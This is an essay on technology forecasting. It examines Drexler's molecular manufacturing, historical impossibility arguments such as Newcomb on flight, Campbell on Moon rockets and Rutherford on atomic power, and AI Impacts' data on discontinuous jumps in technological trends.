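Richard Jones, a physicist who works on soft materials, assesses Drexler's book *Nanosystems* in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He finds no obvious errors in the book and no broken physical laws. He objects that many vital components remain "black boxes" and that Drexler had to estimate where the science was uncertain. At the nanoscale, surfaces attract each other strongly and colliding molecules constantly jostle every part. Jones thinks supporters seriously underestimate the trouble this would cause, especially outside a cold vacuum.

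In a comment on the same page, one of Drexler's supporters argued that for many applications the choice of chemistry matters less than the ability to do engineering design. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who had raised surface physics problems with one proposal for building diamond this way, disagreed and expected similar problems with any other material. In a later comment he complained that nobody had demonstrated even one of the book's chemical steps, about 15 years after researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name in single atoms.

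The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the unfinished parts resemble Leonardo's ball bearings or his wings. If the models already cover those parts, designing them is ordinary, though lengthy, engineering. But if surface chemistry at this scale has effects that the models miss, the margins give little assurance that the design would work.

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but disputes his timing. He argues that the laws of physics would be equally consistent with steady growth for a few more centuries, or with much slower growth for millennia. He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, which he took to mean one to three centuries more, though at a constant pace it means about 60 to 240 years. Both ranges are extrapolated from a quantity that nobody has measured. More usefully,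 he notes that Drexler's only argument for a sudden arrival is that the finished technology would work fast.

An expert committee examined the question at Congress's request in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). According to Open Philanthropy, the committee found no specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable basis for prediction. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies that such systems would eventually reach. The committee recommended experiments to supply "ground truth for abstract models", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

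Drexler later described the Academy's assessment as favourable, which is too generous, since the committee left the question open. But the assessment was better than his critics had led people to expect. The Royal Society had said it saw no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, although Open Philanthropy thinks the Society was mainly addressing an older version of the idea.

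The committee's caution seems right, because a design can be sound on every point its author checked and still fail on one that only an experiment could test.

### Where molecular manufacturing stands now

Researchers have now done some of those experiments. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie et al., 2026), a preprint from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, reports placing carbon on a silicon surface under mechanical control. According to Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026), the researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope to move fragments of two carbon atoms each. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* adds that they also removed selected hydrogen and silicon atoms and formed bonds between carbon atoms through repeated mechanical operations. The co-authors include Robert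 Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who spent two decades on the theory of such reactions.

This largely answers Moriarty's complaint, if other laboratories can repeat it. It is much weaker evidence that a factory is feasible. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single device placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to assemble it, so doing it in three hours would take about five million billion devices working in parallel. The experiments don't test whether anyone could build and run such an array. Future Timeline describes Drexler's vision as still far from reality.

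Drexler favours a different route. His first paper on the subject proposed starting with designed proteins, which researchers can now make routinely. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he describes moving from these to molecular "3D printers" working in liquid, and then step by step to dry factories that make hard materials. He had written little about the move from liquid to dry systems, which is the part Jones doubts. He thought a well-organised effort might build such factories within ten years but didn't expect it to happen, and more than ten years later nobody has built one.

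### Is everything that physics permits achievable?

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch makes the much broader claim that any physical transformation is achievable, given the right knowledge, unless the laws of nature forbid it. He reasons that if a transformation could never be achieved, no matter what anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and such a regularity is a law.

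If Deutsch is right, a technology that physics permits always has some path leading to it, and objections like Jones's are only about how long the path is. But Popper's distinction between laws and trends implies that a regularity can come from circumstances as well as laws. For example, a project might need more of some material than anyone could ever reach from where they started. Deutsch could reply that the laws and circumstances together forbid such a project, but then an engineer would have to know both before calling a project achievable, which makes the thesis less helpful than it seemed.

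Another difficulty with the phrase "given the right knowledge" is that people may have no practical way to find that knowledge. A code can exist even if checking every possibility to find it would take longer than the stars will last. Engineers found good codes by cleverer methods, but there is no guarantee that such methods exist for every problem. Deutsch thinks there is no limit to what people can come to understand, which would answer the objection, but that is a further claim and harder to test.

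The thesis applies to a particular machine only after someone has shown that physics permits that machine. Critics failed to find a physical law that the designs in *Nanosystems* would break, but this is weaker evidence than showing that a complete design obeys every law. The thesis also gives no date by which a machine could be built. Deutsch agrees with Popper that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

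### Birds and other natural examples

A natural example avoids most of these problems, because anything that exists must be possible, whatever the models imply. Drexler points out that Leonardo could be certain some kind of flying machine was possible, since birds, bats and bees already flew.

A working example proves only that things of its kind are possible. The heaviest living birds that fly weigh less than 20 kilograms. If a designer enlarges a bird without changing its shape, its weight grows faster than its wing area, so it has to fly faster to stay up. The power needed per kilogram then rises with the sixth root of the weight. The Wright brothers' first aircraft with a petrol engine weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. An aircraft of that weight would need 1.6 times as much power per kilogram as a 20-kilogram bird of the same shape. Birds were therefore good evidence that wings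 work, but not that a person could fly by flapping them.

Both sides of the argument about nanotechnology appeal to living cells. Drexler argues that they show molecular machines can build things precisely. In Soft Machines, Jones agrees, but adds that cells work on different principles from scaled-down mechanical engineering. The ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, adds about 20 building blocks a second in bacteria. Drexler's proposed devices would work at least 50,000 times as fast, in a dry environment, with materials such as diamond. Cells are therefore strong evidence that some form of molecular manufacturing is possible, but they do little to show that it could reach the speeds Drexler proposes.

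### Date, cost and route

Ball bearings came about 300 years after Leonardo's drawings, orbital flight 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's equation, and practical codes near Shannon's limit 45 years after he published it. Molecular manufacturing has not arrived four decades after *Engines of Creation*. A forecaster could not have told from the arguments alone which wait would be long.

We can also learn little about cost from known principles. Giving one kilogram the speed of a satellite takes about 30 million joules, or roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. Customers have generally paid thousands of dollars a kilogram or more, because most of the money goes on building and operating the rocket. Drexler's estimate that a nanofactory could make solar material for about one cent per square metre has the same weakness, because he assumes that raw materials will be the main cost and leaves out the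 cost of developing the factory.

A technology may also be reached by a route that the argument from principle never mentioned. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman saw that tiny machines could in principle put atoms wherever a chemist wanted them. As Drexler notes, biochemists later learned to make DNA to order with chemical tricks instead of such machines. To predict a date, a forecaster has to know the route before choosing a trend to extend. For molecular manufacturing, one could plot how many atoms a microscope can place in an hour, or how large a structure people can build from designed proteins. These trends could give very different dates, and the physics of the finished factory doesn't show which one to use.

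## Why do some arguments for impossibility fail and others hold?

Because an impossibility argument has to cover every design, a single unforeseen one is enough to refute it. Most such arguments have this form:

1. Any machine that did the job would belong to a certain class.
2. No machine in that class can work.
3. So no machine can do the job.

Critics tend to focus on the second step, where they can use physics they know well. They often leave the first step unstated, and most of the famous failed arguments went wrong at that step.

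### Newcomb and the flying machine

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), argued from the way weight grows with size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the first successful machine would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

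In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he repeated the argument in an essay that he later included in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He considered it virtually proved that nobody could build a practical flying machine from "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force".

The scaling law is correct, but it leaves out speed. A machine with all its dimensions doubled can stay up, as an enlarged bird can, by flying 1.4 times as fast, but the power it needs per kilogram rises with the sixth root of its weight. The law therefore sets a maximum size only when combined with a figure for how much power an engine can deliver for its weight.

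Newcomb gave no such figure, and he considered only steam and electric engines. In 1896 Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution flew an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 11 kilograms for a kilometre, on about one horsepower. By the sixth-root rule, a 340-kilogram version, as heavy as the Wrights' aircraft with its pilot, would need about 55 horsepower. Langley's assistant Charles Manly had already built a petrol engine with nearly that much power when Newcomb wrote his second essay.

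| Engine | Power | Weight | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Wrights asked manufacturers for | 8 horsepower | 90 kg | 66 |
| The Wrights' own engine, 1903 | 12 horsepower | 80 kg | 110 |
| Manly's engine for Langley, 1903 | 52 horsepower | 94 kg | 410 |

Langley's full-size machine had enough power but fell into the Potomac twice that autumn. The Wrights flew with less than a quarter as much power because they had better wings and propellers and, unlike Langley, were not enlarging a smaller model.

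Newcomb admitted that his law applied only to machines "on the same model". Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could change the model as the machine grew, in effect by joining many small machines together. Newcomb agreed but asked how anyone would combine the forces of the small machines, and he did not change his conclusion.

Newcomb made a similar mistake about materials. In 1901 he wanted a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Aluminium nearly meets the weight, but no metal that thin is stiff. But a wing doesn't have to be a solid sheet. The Wrights stretched cloth over two light wooden frames and joined them with struts and wires. This structure was stiff because the frames were far apart, like the top and bottom of a bridge truss. Octave Chanute had tested a glider built this way in 1896. So Newcomb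 was wrong even about the materials and engines known at the time.

Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his verdict when it reported that flight in 1911.

### Campbell's Moon rocket

In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket to the Moon and back would have to weigh a million tons at launch for every pound of payload, a ratio of about 2.2 billion to one. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes and brought back a capsule of about 5 tonnes, a ratio of roughly 600 to one.

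Campbell's algebra was sound. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke traced the error to the flight plan Campbell had assumed, which combined a wasteful path with a very low acceleration. A rocket that climbs straight up with a thrust of twice its weight uses half of that thrust to hold itself up. If the thrust is only 10 percent more than the weight, the rocket uses ten-elevenths of it this way.

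The rocket equation implies that the required mass grows exponentially with the change in speed, so a poor flight plan has an enormous effect on the answer. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, and ignoring the weight of the tanks, Campbell's ratio corresponds to a total change in speed of about 65 kilometres per second. An Apollo mission needed about 18, so an error of less than a factor of four in speed produced an error of a factor of several million in mass.

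To show that the trip was impracticable, Campbell would have had to use the best flight plan, and others had already published much lower figures. *Rocket Ship Plans*, a newspaper report from 1938, describes a British scheme for a 5,000-ton ship with a 20-ton cabin that would burn three successive charges of propellant. Time later reported a calculation that launching a 100-ton spaceship would take nearly 8,000 tons of propellant. These ships had different tasks, but both ratios are far below a billion to one.

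Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces Clarke's discussion of A. W. Bickerton, a professor who dismissed Moon rockets in 1926. Bickerton calculated that a gram moving fast enough to escape the Earth has 15,180 calories of energy, whereas a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. He reasoned that the explosive could not lift even itself, so he thought the proposal "basically impossible".

Clarke first replied that kerosene and liquid oxygen hold more energy than nitroglycerine. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because even hydrogen and oxygen release only about 3,200 calories per gram. His second reply does answer it, by pointing out that the fuel does not have to escape. The rocket can burn it close to the Earth and transfer its energy to the payload. Bickerton had tacitly assumed that all the fuel had to make the whole trip.

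### Rutherford and Szilard

The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, had better evidence for his denial. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of his lecture that September, records his warning that hopes of getting power from transmuting atoms were "the merest moonshine". *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History, reported that he called the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing".

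Rutherford's colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had been splitting lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, 34 times the energy of a proton accelerated through 500,000 volts. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. The rest lost their energy to the electrons in the target, so the experimenters put in about three million times as much energy as they got out. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, therefore finds Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context, and compares the method to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN. Europhysics News (2011) judges the remark true of a single reaction, but not of a chain reaction.

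Rutherford was aware of the amount of energy in the nucleus. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. It is unclear how broad he meant his denial to be, because reports of his words differ. In one he limits it to present means and knowledge, and in another he doubts that anyone will ever get useful power from the atom. The narrower claim was correct, but the wider one required him to rule out every nuclear reaction, including any set off by neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. In the same lecture, Rutherford had called the neutron a powerful tool for research.

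The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the lecture in London. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* notes that the newspaper article dealt with protons and mentioned neutrons only briefly. Szilard saw that neutrons might avoid the problem with protons. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it and it loses little energy to electrons. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the number of reactions would double at every step. After about 80 doublings, the reactions would have involved as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains.

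Szilard's argument that a chain reaction was possible lacked its most important part, because he did not know of any element that could sustain one. He suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. His 1934 patent application relied on particles made of several neutrons, which could not have worked as he described. Physicists found the missing reaction when they discovered uranium fission in 1938, and the first chain reaction ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In 1933 nobody had good grounds to say either that atomic power would come or that it never would.

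### Abbe's limit

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the finest detail that a microscope can show. When light passes through a fine pattern it spreads into several beams, and the finer the pattern, the wider the angle between them. If the lens doesn't catch at least two of the beams, the image contains no trace of the pattern. The smallest spacing it can show is

wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

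With green light and a very good lens, a conventional light microscope can resolve details down to about 180 nanometres, while a typical protein is only a few nanometres across. Chipmakers ran into the same diffraction limit when they tried to print finer lines.

Abbe assumed that the whole specimen sends light through the lens at once. But biologists can label a specimen with fluorescent dyes, which glow when lit, and can switch these dyes on and off. In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed adding a second, ring-shaped beam that stops the dye from glowing except near the centre of the ring. The ring is itself blurred, but the glowing spot in the middle shrinks as the beam gets brighter. The resolution improves by a factor of

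√(1 + I / Iₛ)

where I is the brightness of the ring and Iₛ is a constant that depends on the dye. When I is 99 times Iₛ, the limit falls from 180 nanometres to 18.

In another method, which several groups demonstrated in 2006, only a few scattered molecules glow at a time. Each one appears as a blurred spot, and if no other spot overlaps it, a computer can find its centre precisely. The error is the width of the blur divided by the square root of the number of photons. With a blur of 75 nanometres and 400 photons, the error is about 4 nanometres. The microscope repeats this thousands of times and plots all the centres.

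Two molecules 20 nanometres apart that glow at the same time still merge into one spot, as Abbe's formula implies. The new methods work because the molecules don't glow at the same time. Abbe's limit was therefore a good guide for designing an ordinary microscope in 1980, but it didn't justify saying that no light microscope would ever show finer detail.

### Perpetual motion

Inventors have tried for centuries to build a machine that does useful work forever without fuel. One popular design is a wheel with hinged weights that swing outwards on one side, so that this side always seems heavier. A critic can show that it fails without analysing the forces on every hinge. After a full turn, each weight is back at its starting height, so gravity has done no net work, however many weights the wheel has and however its hinges are designed.

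Conservation of energy extends this reasoning to springs, magnets and everything else. A machine that has returned to its starting state has the same energy as before, so the energy for any work it has done must have come from outside.

Some proposals obey this law and still fail. A ship might take heat from the sea and use it to turn the propeller, leaving slightly cooler water behind. The French engineer Sadi Carnot found the reason why this cannot work in 1824. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is

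1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 550 kelvin and rejects it at 300 can convert at most 45 percent. If the ship has nothing colder than the sea to reject heat into, the two temperatures are equal and the fraction is zero.

To prove this, suppose an engine were more efficient than the formula allows. Its work could drive an ideal engine in reverse, as a heat pump. Together the two would move heat from a cold place to a hot one with no other effect, which contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. The proof doesn't depend on steam or pistons, so it applied to diesel engines and gas turbines long before anyone built them.

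### Signalling faster than light

In special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. Suppose someone on Earth could send a message to a remote station at four times the speed of light. For the crew of a ship moving in the same direction at half the speed of light, the message would arrive before it was sent. If the ship were passing the station and the crew replied by the same method, their answer would reach Earth before the original message had left. So if faster-than-light signals are possible, either messages can be sent to the past or relativity is wrong, whatever carries the signal.

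Quantum mechanics lets physicists prepare two photons so that measuring one immediately tells them what the same measurement on the other will show, however far away it is. The photons can't carry a message this way, because the results are random and each is equally frequent at the far end whatever anybody does at the near end. In the early 1980s the physicist Nick Herbert suggested that the receiver could get around this by making many copies of a photon and working out from them which measurement the sender had chosen.

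The fault in Herbert's scheme was not obvious. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which the scheme required. Quantum processes are linear, so a copier that turns A into AA and B into BB must turn the combination A + B into AA + BB. A true copy would be (A + B)(A + B), which also contains AB and BA. A physicist could have correctly rejected the scheme because of relativity before knowing where it went wrong.

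### How a law can cover unknown designs

Newcomb compared flying to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. Squaring the circle means drawing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. Each step finds where lines and circles cross, so starting from a length of 1, the only lengths anyone can construct come from whole numbers through arithmetic and square roots. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not such a number. His proof also rules out constructions nobody has tried, because it applies to the permitted steps rather than to known attempts.

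Conservation laws apply even to machines that nobody has designed yet. If every interaction between a machine's parts conserves energy, the whole machine does too, however the parts are arranged. A survey of known engines provides no comparable argument that the next engine must have the same limits.

An impossibility theorem holds only under its premises, but these are stated, so people can check whether they apply. For example, no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can trisect every angle, but Archimedes knew how to do it with a ruler that has two marks on it.

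Physical laws, unlike theorems, rest on evidence and could turn out to be wrong. But to get around one, an inventor would need a process that behaves differently from every process tested so far, not just a new arrangement of known parts.

An argument for impossibility can also fail because it adds a hidden premise to a sound law. In his 1903 essay, Newcomb marvelled at a newly discovered substance, evidently radium, that seemed almost to "embody perpetual motion itself". A gram of radium gives off about 100 calories an hour and takes about 1,600 years to lose half its radioactivity. The heat comes from energy stored in the nucleus, so radium doesn't violate the law of conservation of energy. But a physicist in 1890 who had used that law to deny that a gram of anything could stay hot for centuries would have been wrong, because he would also have been assuming that physicists had found every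 store of energy.

### Clarke's two diagnoses

Clarke sorted mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. A failure of nerve happens when a critic has all the relevant facts but cannot see what follows from them. A failure of imagination happens when a critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for an important one that nobody has discovered yet. Newcomb's and Campbell's claims belong to the first kind, and Clarke put Rutherford's in the second.

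The distinction is useful because only a failure of nerve can be avoided at the time. Anyone could have checked Newcomb's argument in 1903 against the weight of Manly's engine. Uranium fission was not yet known in 1933, so nobody could have checked Rutherford's argument against it, although they could have noticed that his evidence was about protons.

The diagnoses are less convincing as an account of what the critics were thinking. Arsov reproduces Clarke's passage on the astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley, who called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before Sputnik. Press reports at the time show that Woolley also doubted anyone would pay for it, which is a forecast about budgets. Clarke also includes Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, who told a Senate committee in 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union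 flew a missile with roughly that range in 1957. Bush was too pessimistic about the date, but he had not claimed that the rocket was physically impossible.

### Correct denials

Clarke concluded, in what is now known as his first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is impossible is "very probably wrong". His examples can't support this, because he deliberately looked for prophets who had failed. Twenty famous blunders could come from a total of forty denials or forty thousand, and the error rate would be very different in each case. Finding the real rate would mean collecting denials as scientists make them, before anyone knows the outcome.

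People forget correct claims that something is impossible because they make dull stories. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, and people don't cite this as an example of closed-mindedness. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had apparently travelled 730 kilometres in about 60 nanoseconds less than light would take. Most physicists didn't believe the result, and the main cause of the error turned out to be a badly connected optical cable.

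In his 1901 article, Newcomb also correctly denied that explosions could bring rain, though few people remember him for it. Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called this absurd, while more cautious people thought it worth a try. Newcomb sided with the scientists and compared the plan to blowing up the water in New York Harbor to raise the tide.

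His 1903 essay also rejects a balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known material could withstand the pressure. This argument rests on a survey of materials, and he was wrong about aeroplanes when he used the same weak kind of argument, yet nobody has built such a balloon in more than 120 years. Even a uniform diamond shell light enough to float would buckle, although engineers have proposed layered shells that might not. Surveys of known methods can therefore be right for a long time, and they are often the best evidence available. They justify saying that something can't be done now, and sometimes that it is unlikely to be done soon.

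### Alternative routes

The writer Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists focus on one way of doing something and assume that its problems make the technology impossible. A technology is feasible if even one approach works. People now fly with balloons, propellers, jets and rockets, none of which works like a bird's wing.

Suppose there are five independent routes to a goal, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 41 percent. A critic could be right that each route is a long shot and still be badly wrong to conclude that the goal is too.

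The same reasoning applies to the steps within a project. If a project has three steps and the best-known method for each has an even chance of working, multiplying those chances gives the project a 12.5 percent chance of success. If each step has three independent methods, each with an even chance of working, the chance of success is 87.5 percent for each step and 67 percent for the whole project.

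These results depend heavily on the routes being independent, which real routes rarely are. Suppose all five routes need the same new material, which has a 20 percent chance of becoming available. If it does, each route independently has a 50 percent chance of working. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only 19 percent.

Gwern gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project pursued several methods of enriching uranium and also produced plutonium, so that it could survive the failure of any one route. But every route depended on fission releasing enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and all of them would have failed if it had released too few. Gwern accepts that some technologies have a bottleneck of this kind, and that a proof from thermodynamics or information theory can rule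 out a goal altogether, however many routes there are.

Trying several routes also takes money. The Manhattan Project could afford to try its routes in parallel, but a company that can fund only one of the five has a 10 percent chance of success, unless it learns early that its choice is failing and can switch.

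## When does a conceptual breakthrough outrun a trend?

An overlooked method can undermine a trend forecast as well as an argument that a technology is impossible. If a new method is far better than the old ones as soon as it works, a date extrapolated from the old ones will be too late. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the histories of 38 technological trends to find out how often this happens.

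### How often trends jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured each jump by how many years ahead of the trend it came. In its example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least a century, and robust if the new value clearly lies outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

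Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
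| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon's crossing | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | critical temperature | 140 |

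Averaged over the trends, jumps like these came at a rate of about 0.1 percent a year, but they supplied about 14 percent of all progress because each one was so big. For example, a trend that gains an extra century of progress once in a thousand years makes 1,100 years' worth of progress in that time, and the single jump supplies one-eleventh of it. At that rate, a forecaster who extends a curve for 20 years faces about a 2 percent chance of such a jump.

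The true chance for an ordinary trend is probably lower. AI Impacts looked for trends that might have jumped and offered a bounty for suggestions, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. Four of the ten events also come from measures of how fast something can cross the Atlantic, so the ten are not independent.

Deciding what counts as a jump takes judgement too. The study found 39 large jumps, but Grace judged only 14 of them robust (one event can cause jumps in several trends). The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship weight had been growing exponentially. But the warships AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing more like a hyperbola, the shape von Foerster fitted to world population. Measured against a hyperbola, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Grace would be surprised if better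 data added or removed more than three entries on the list.

Only six of the study's 20 robust jumps were smaller ones, worth between 10 and 100 years of progress. Jumps of this size are probably more common than the count suggests, but they are hard to tell from noise. They matter for a technology like the battery airliner, which is 12 years away on the trend, because a 12-year jump would make it possible at once.

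Measuring a breakthrough in years of progress also makes it look larger when the earlier trend was slow. By the crossing-date formula, multiplying a quantity by k is equivalent to ln(k)/r years of progress, where r is the trend's growth rate. Nuclear weapons multiplied the power of explosives by more than 2,000, which was equivalent to millennia of progress because explosives had been improving so slowly. Multiplying the number of transistors on a chip by the same factor would be equivalent to only 22 years. To put transistor counts a century ahead of their trend, an invention would have to multiply them by about a million billion.

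### A new physical effect

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, this rating rose from around 0.5 to 2. The plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had a rating of about 4,500.

In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) suggests two reasons why progress in explosives came in one step. First, nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium about 80 million, with hardly anything in between. But a powerful new principle can still start weakly. The first jet-propelled cars to beat piston-engined ones were only a little faster, and widened their lead later. Her second reason is that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could have started with a weak bomb and improved it.

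A reader rightly objected that some nuclear weapons have a small total yield, such as the American Davy Crockett, whose yield was as low as 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still roughly 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

The bomb was a much less obvious advance in cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because it compares finished nuclear bombs with bare TNT at 1920 prices. Extending past trends would have given a badly wrong estimate of when one aircraft could destroy a city, but it might have correctly predicted the price of explosive energy.

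Nothing in the record of chemical explosives suggested that an atomic bomb was possible. The warning came late, from physics. Szilard imagined a chain reaction in 1933, but most physicists came to think a bomb plausible only from about 1939, after the discovery of fission. A forecaster who followed nuclear physics would have had about six years' notice before the first bomb was tested in 1945.

### A faster curve that has to pass a threshold

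The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 48 kilometres an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred metres, and aeroplanes got faster before one crossed the Atlantic. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop in 1919, they took about 16 hours and travelled four times as fast as the best liner.

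The date of that jump depended on the range of aircraft, which had its own trend. The record distance for a flight round a closed circuit rose from 234 kilometres in November 1909 to 1,010 in September 1912. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached 2,600 kilometres, about the distance Grace gives for the crossing, in the summer of 1914. The American aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss had prepared a flying boat for an attempt that August, but the First World War began. The match is partly luck, since the record hardly moved in 1913. Even so, the distance records, unlike the speed records of ships, gave good reason to expect a crossing within a few years.

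With missiles, physics made the jump unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its launch speed. Ignoring the air and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest range is

launch speed² / g

and the missile reaches it when launched at 45 degrees. To cover 2,600 kilometres it needs a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second, which means a speed over the ground of 3.6 kilometres per second, or roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record before the missile, the Lockheed Constellation, crossed at 288 knots. A ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic at all therefore had to be about 24 times as fast.

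Here too, a date could be estimated from the growth in the new technology's range. Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of about 320 kilometres in 1944, and the Soviet R-5 reached 1,200 in 1953. At that rate of growth, range would reach 2,600 kilometres in about 1958. The Soviet Union successfully tested its first intercontinental missile, the R-7, in August 1957. Western forecasters would have found this calculation harder because the Soviet figures were secret.

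The telegraph had likewise been carrying messages overland for more than a decade before 1858, when a cable first joined Ireland to Newfoundland. Until then, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship, which took over a week. The cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. It failed within weeks, and the next working cable took another eight years, mostly because investors had lost confidence. A forecaster in the 1840s could have foreseen the jump in speed, but would have had trouble guessing when someone would pay for it.

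A forecaster can look for jumps of this kind by identifying other technologies that would already hold the record if they could meet its entry condition, then extending the trend in whatever they still lack.

### Measures that few people were trying to improve

The Paris Gun, which Germany built to shell Paris from about 120 kilometres away, fired shells to an altitude of 40 kilometres. The previous jump in AI Impacts' altitude data came in 1803, when a balloon reached about 7 kilometres. The gun was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive and its barrel wore out quickly, but it was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier if anyone had thought it worthwhile. If so, the earlier altitude records reflected what people wanted from guns and balloons more than what engineers could do.

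The *Great Eastern* seems to be a similar case. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but that trade never had enough customers. The ship ran at a loss, and by many measures no one built a larger one for about forty years.

The study's averages fit this explanation. Measures of one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. When many people compete to improve something, they have usually taken the easy gains already. But this is only a plausible reading, since Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer where people try harder. If it is right, a sudden jump is less likely to help a project that must reach a threshold of cost or efficiency that a whole industry is working on.

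A new idea can still make a neglected measure jump. The George Washington Bridge in New York has a main span of 1,067 metres, nearly twice the previous record. Its engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a theory that a long deck's weight would keep it steady, so the deck needed much less stiffening. The deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, compared with about 60 times for most long suspension bridges at the time.

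### Superconductivity

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below its critical temperature. An important threshold is 77 kelvin (K), the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, because a material that superconducts above it can be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than liquid helium. Room temperature is about 293 K.

The first known superconductor, mercury, discovered in 1911, had a critical temperature of 4.2 K. By 1974 the record was 23.2 K, for a compound of niobium and germanium. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the old rate of progress at 0.41 K a year. At that rate, the record would have passed 77 K in 2105.

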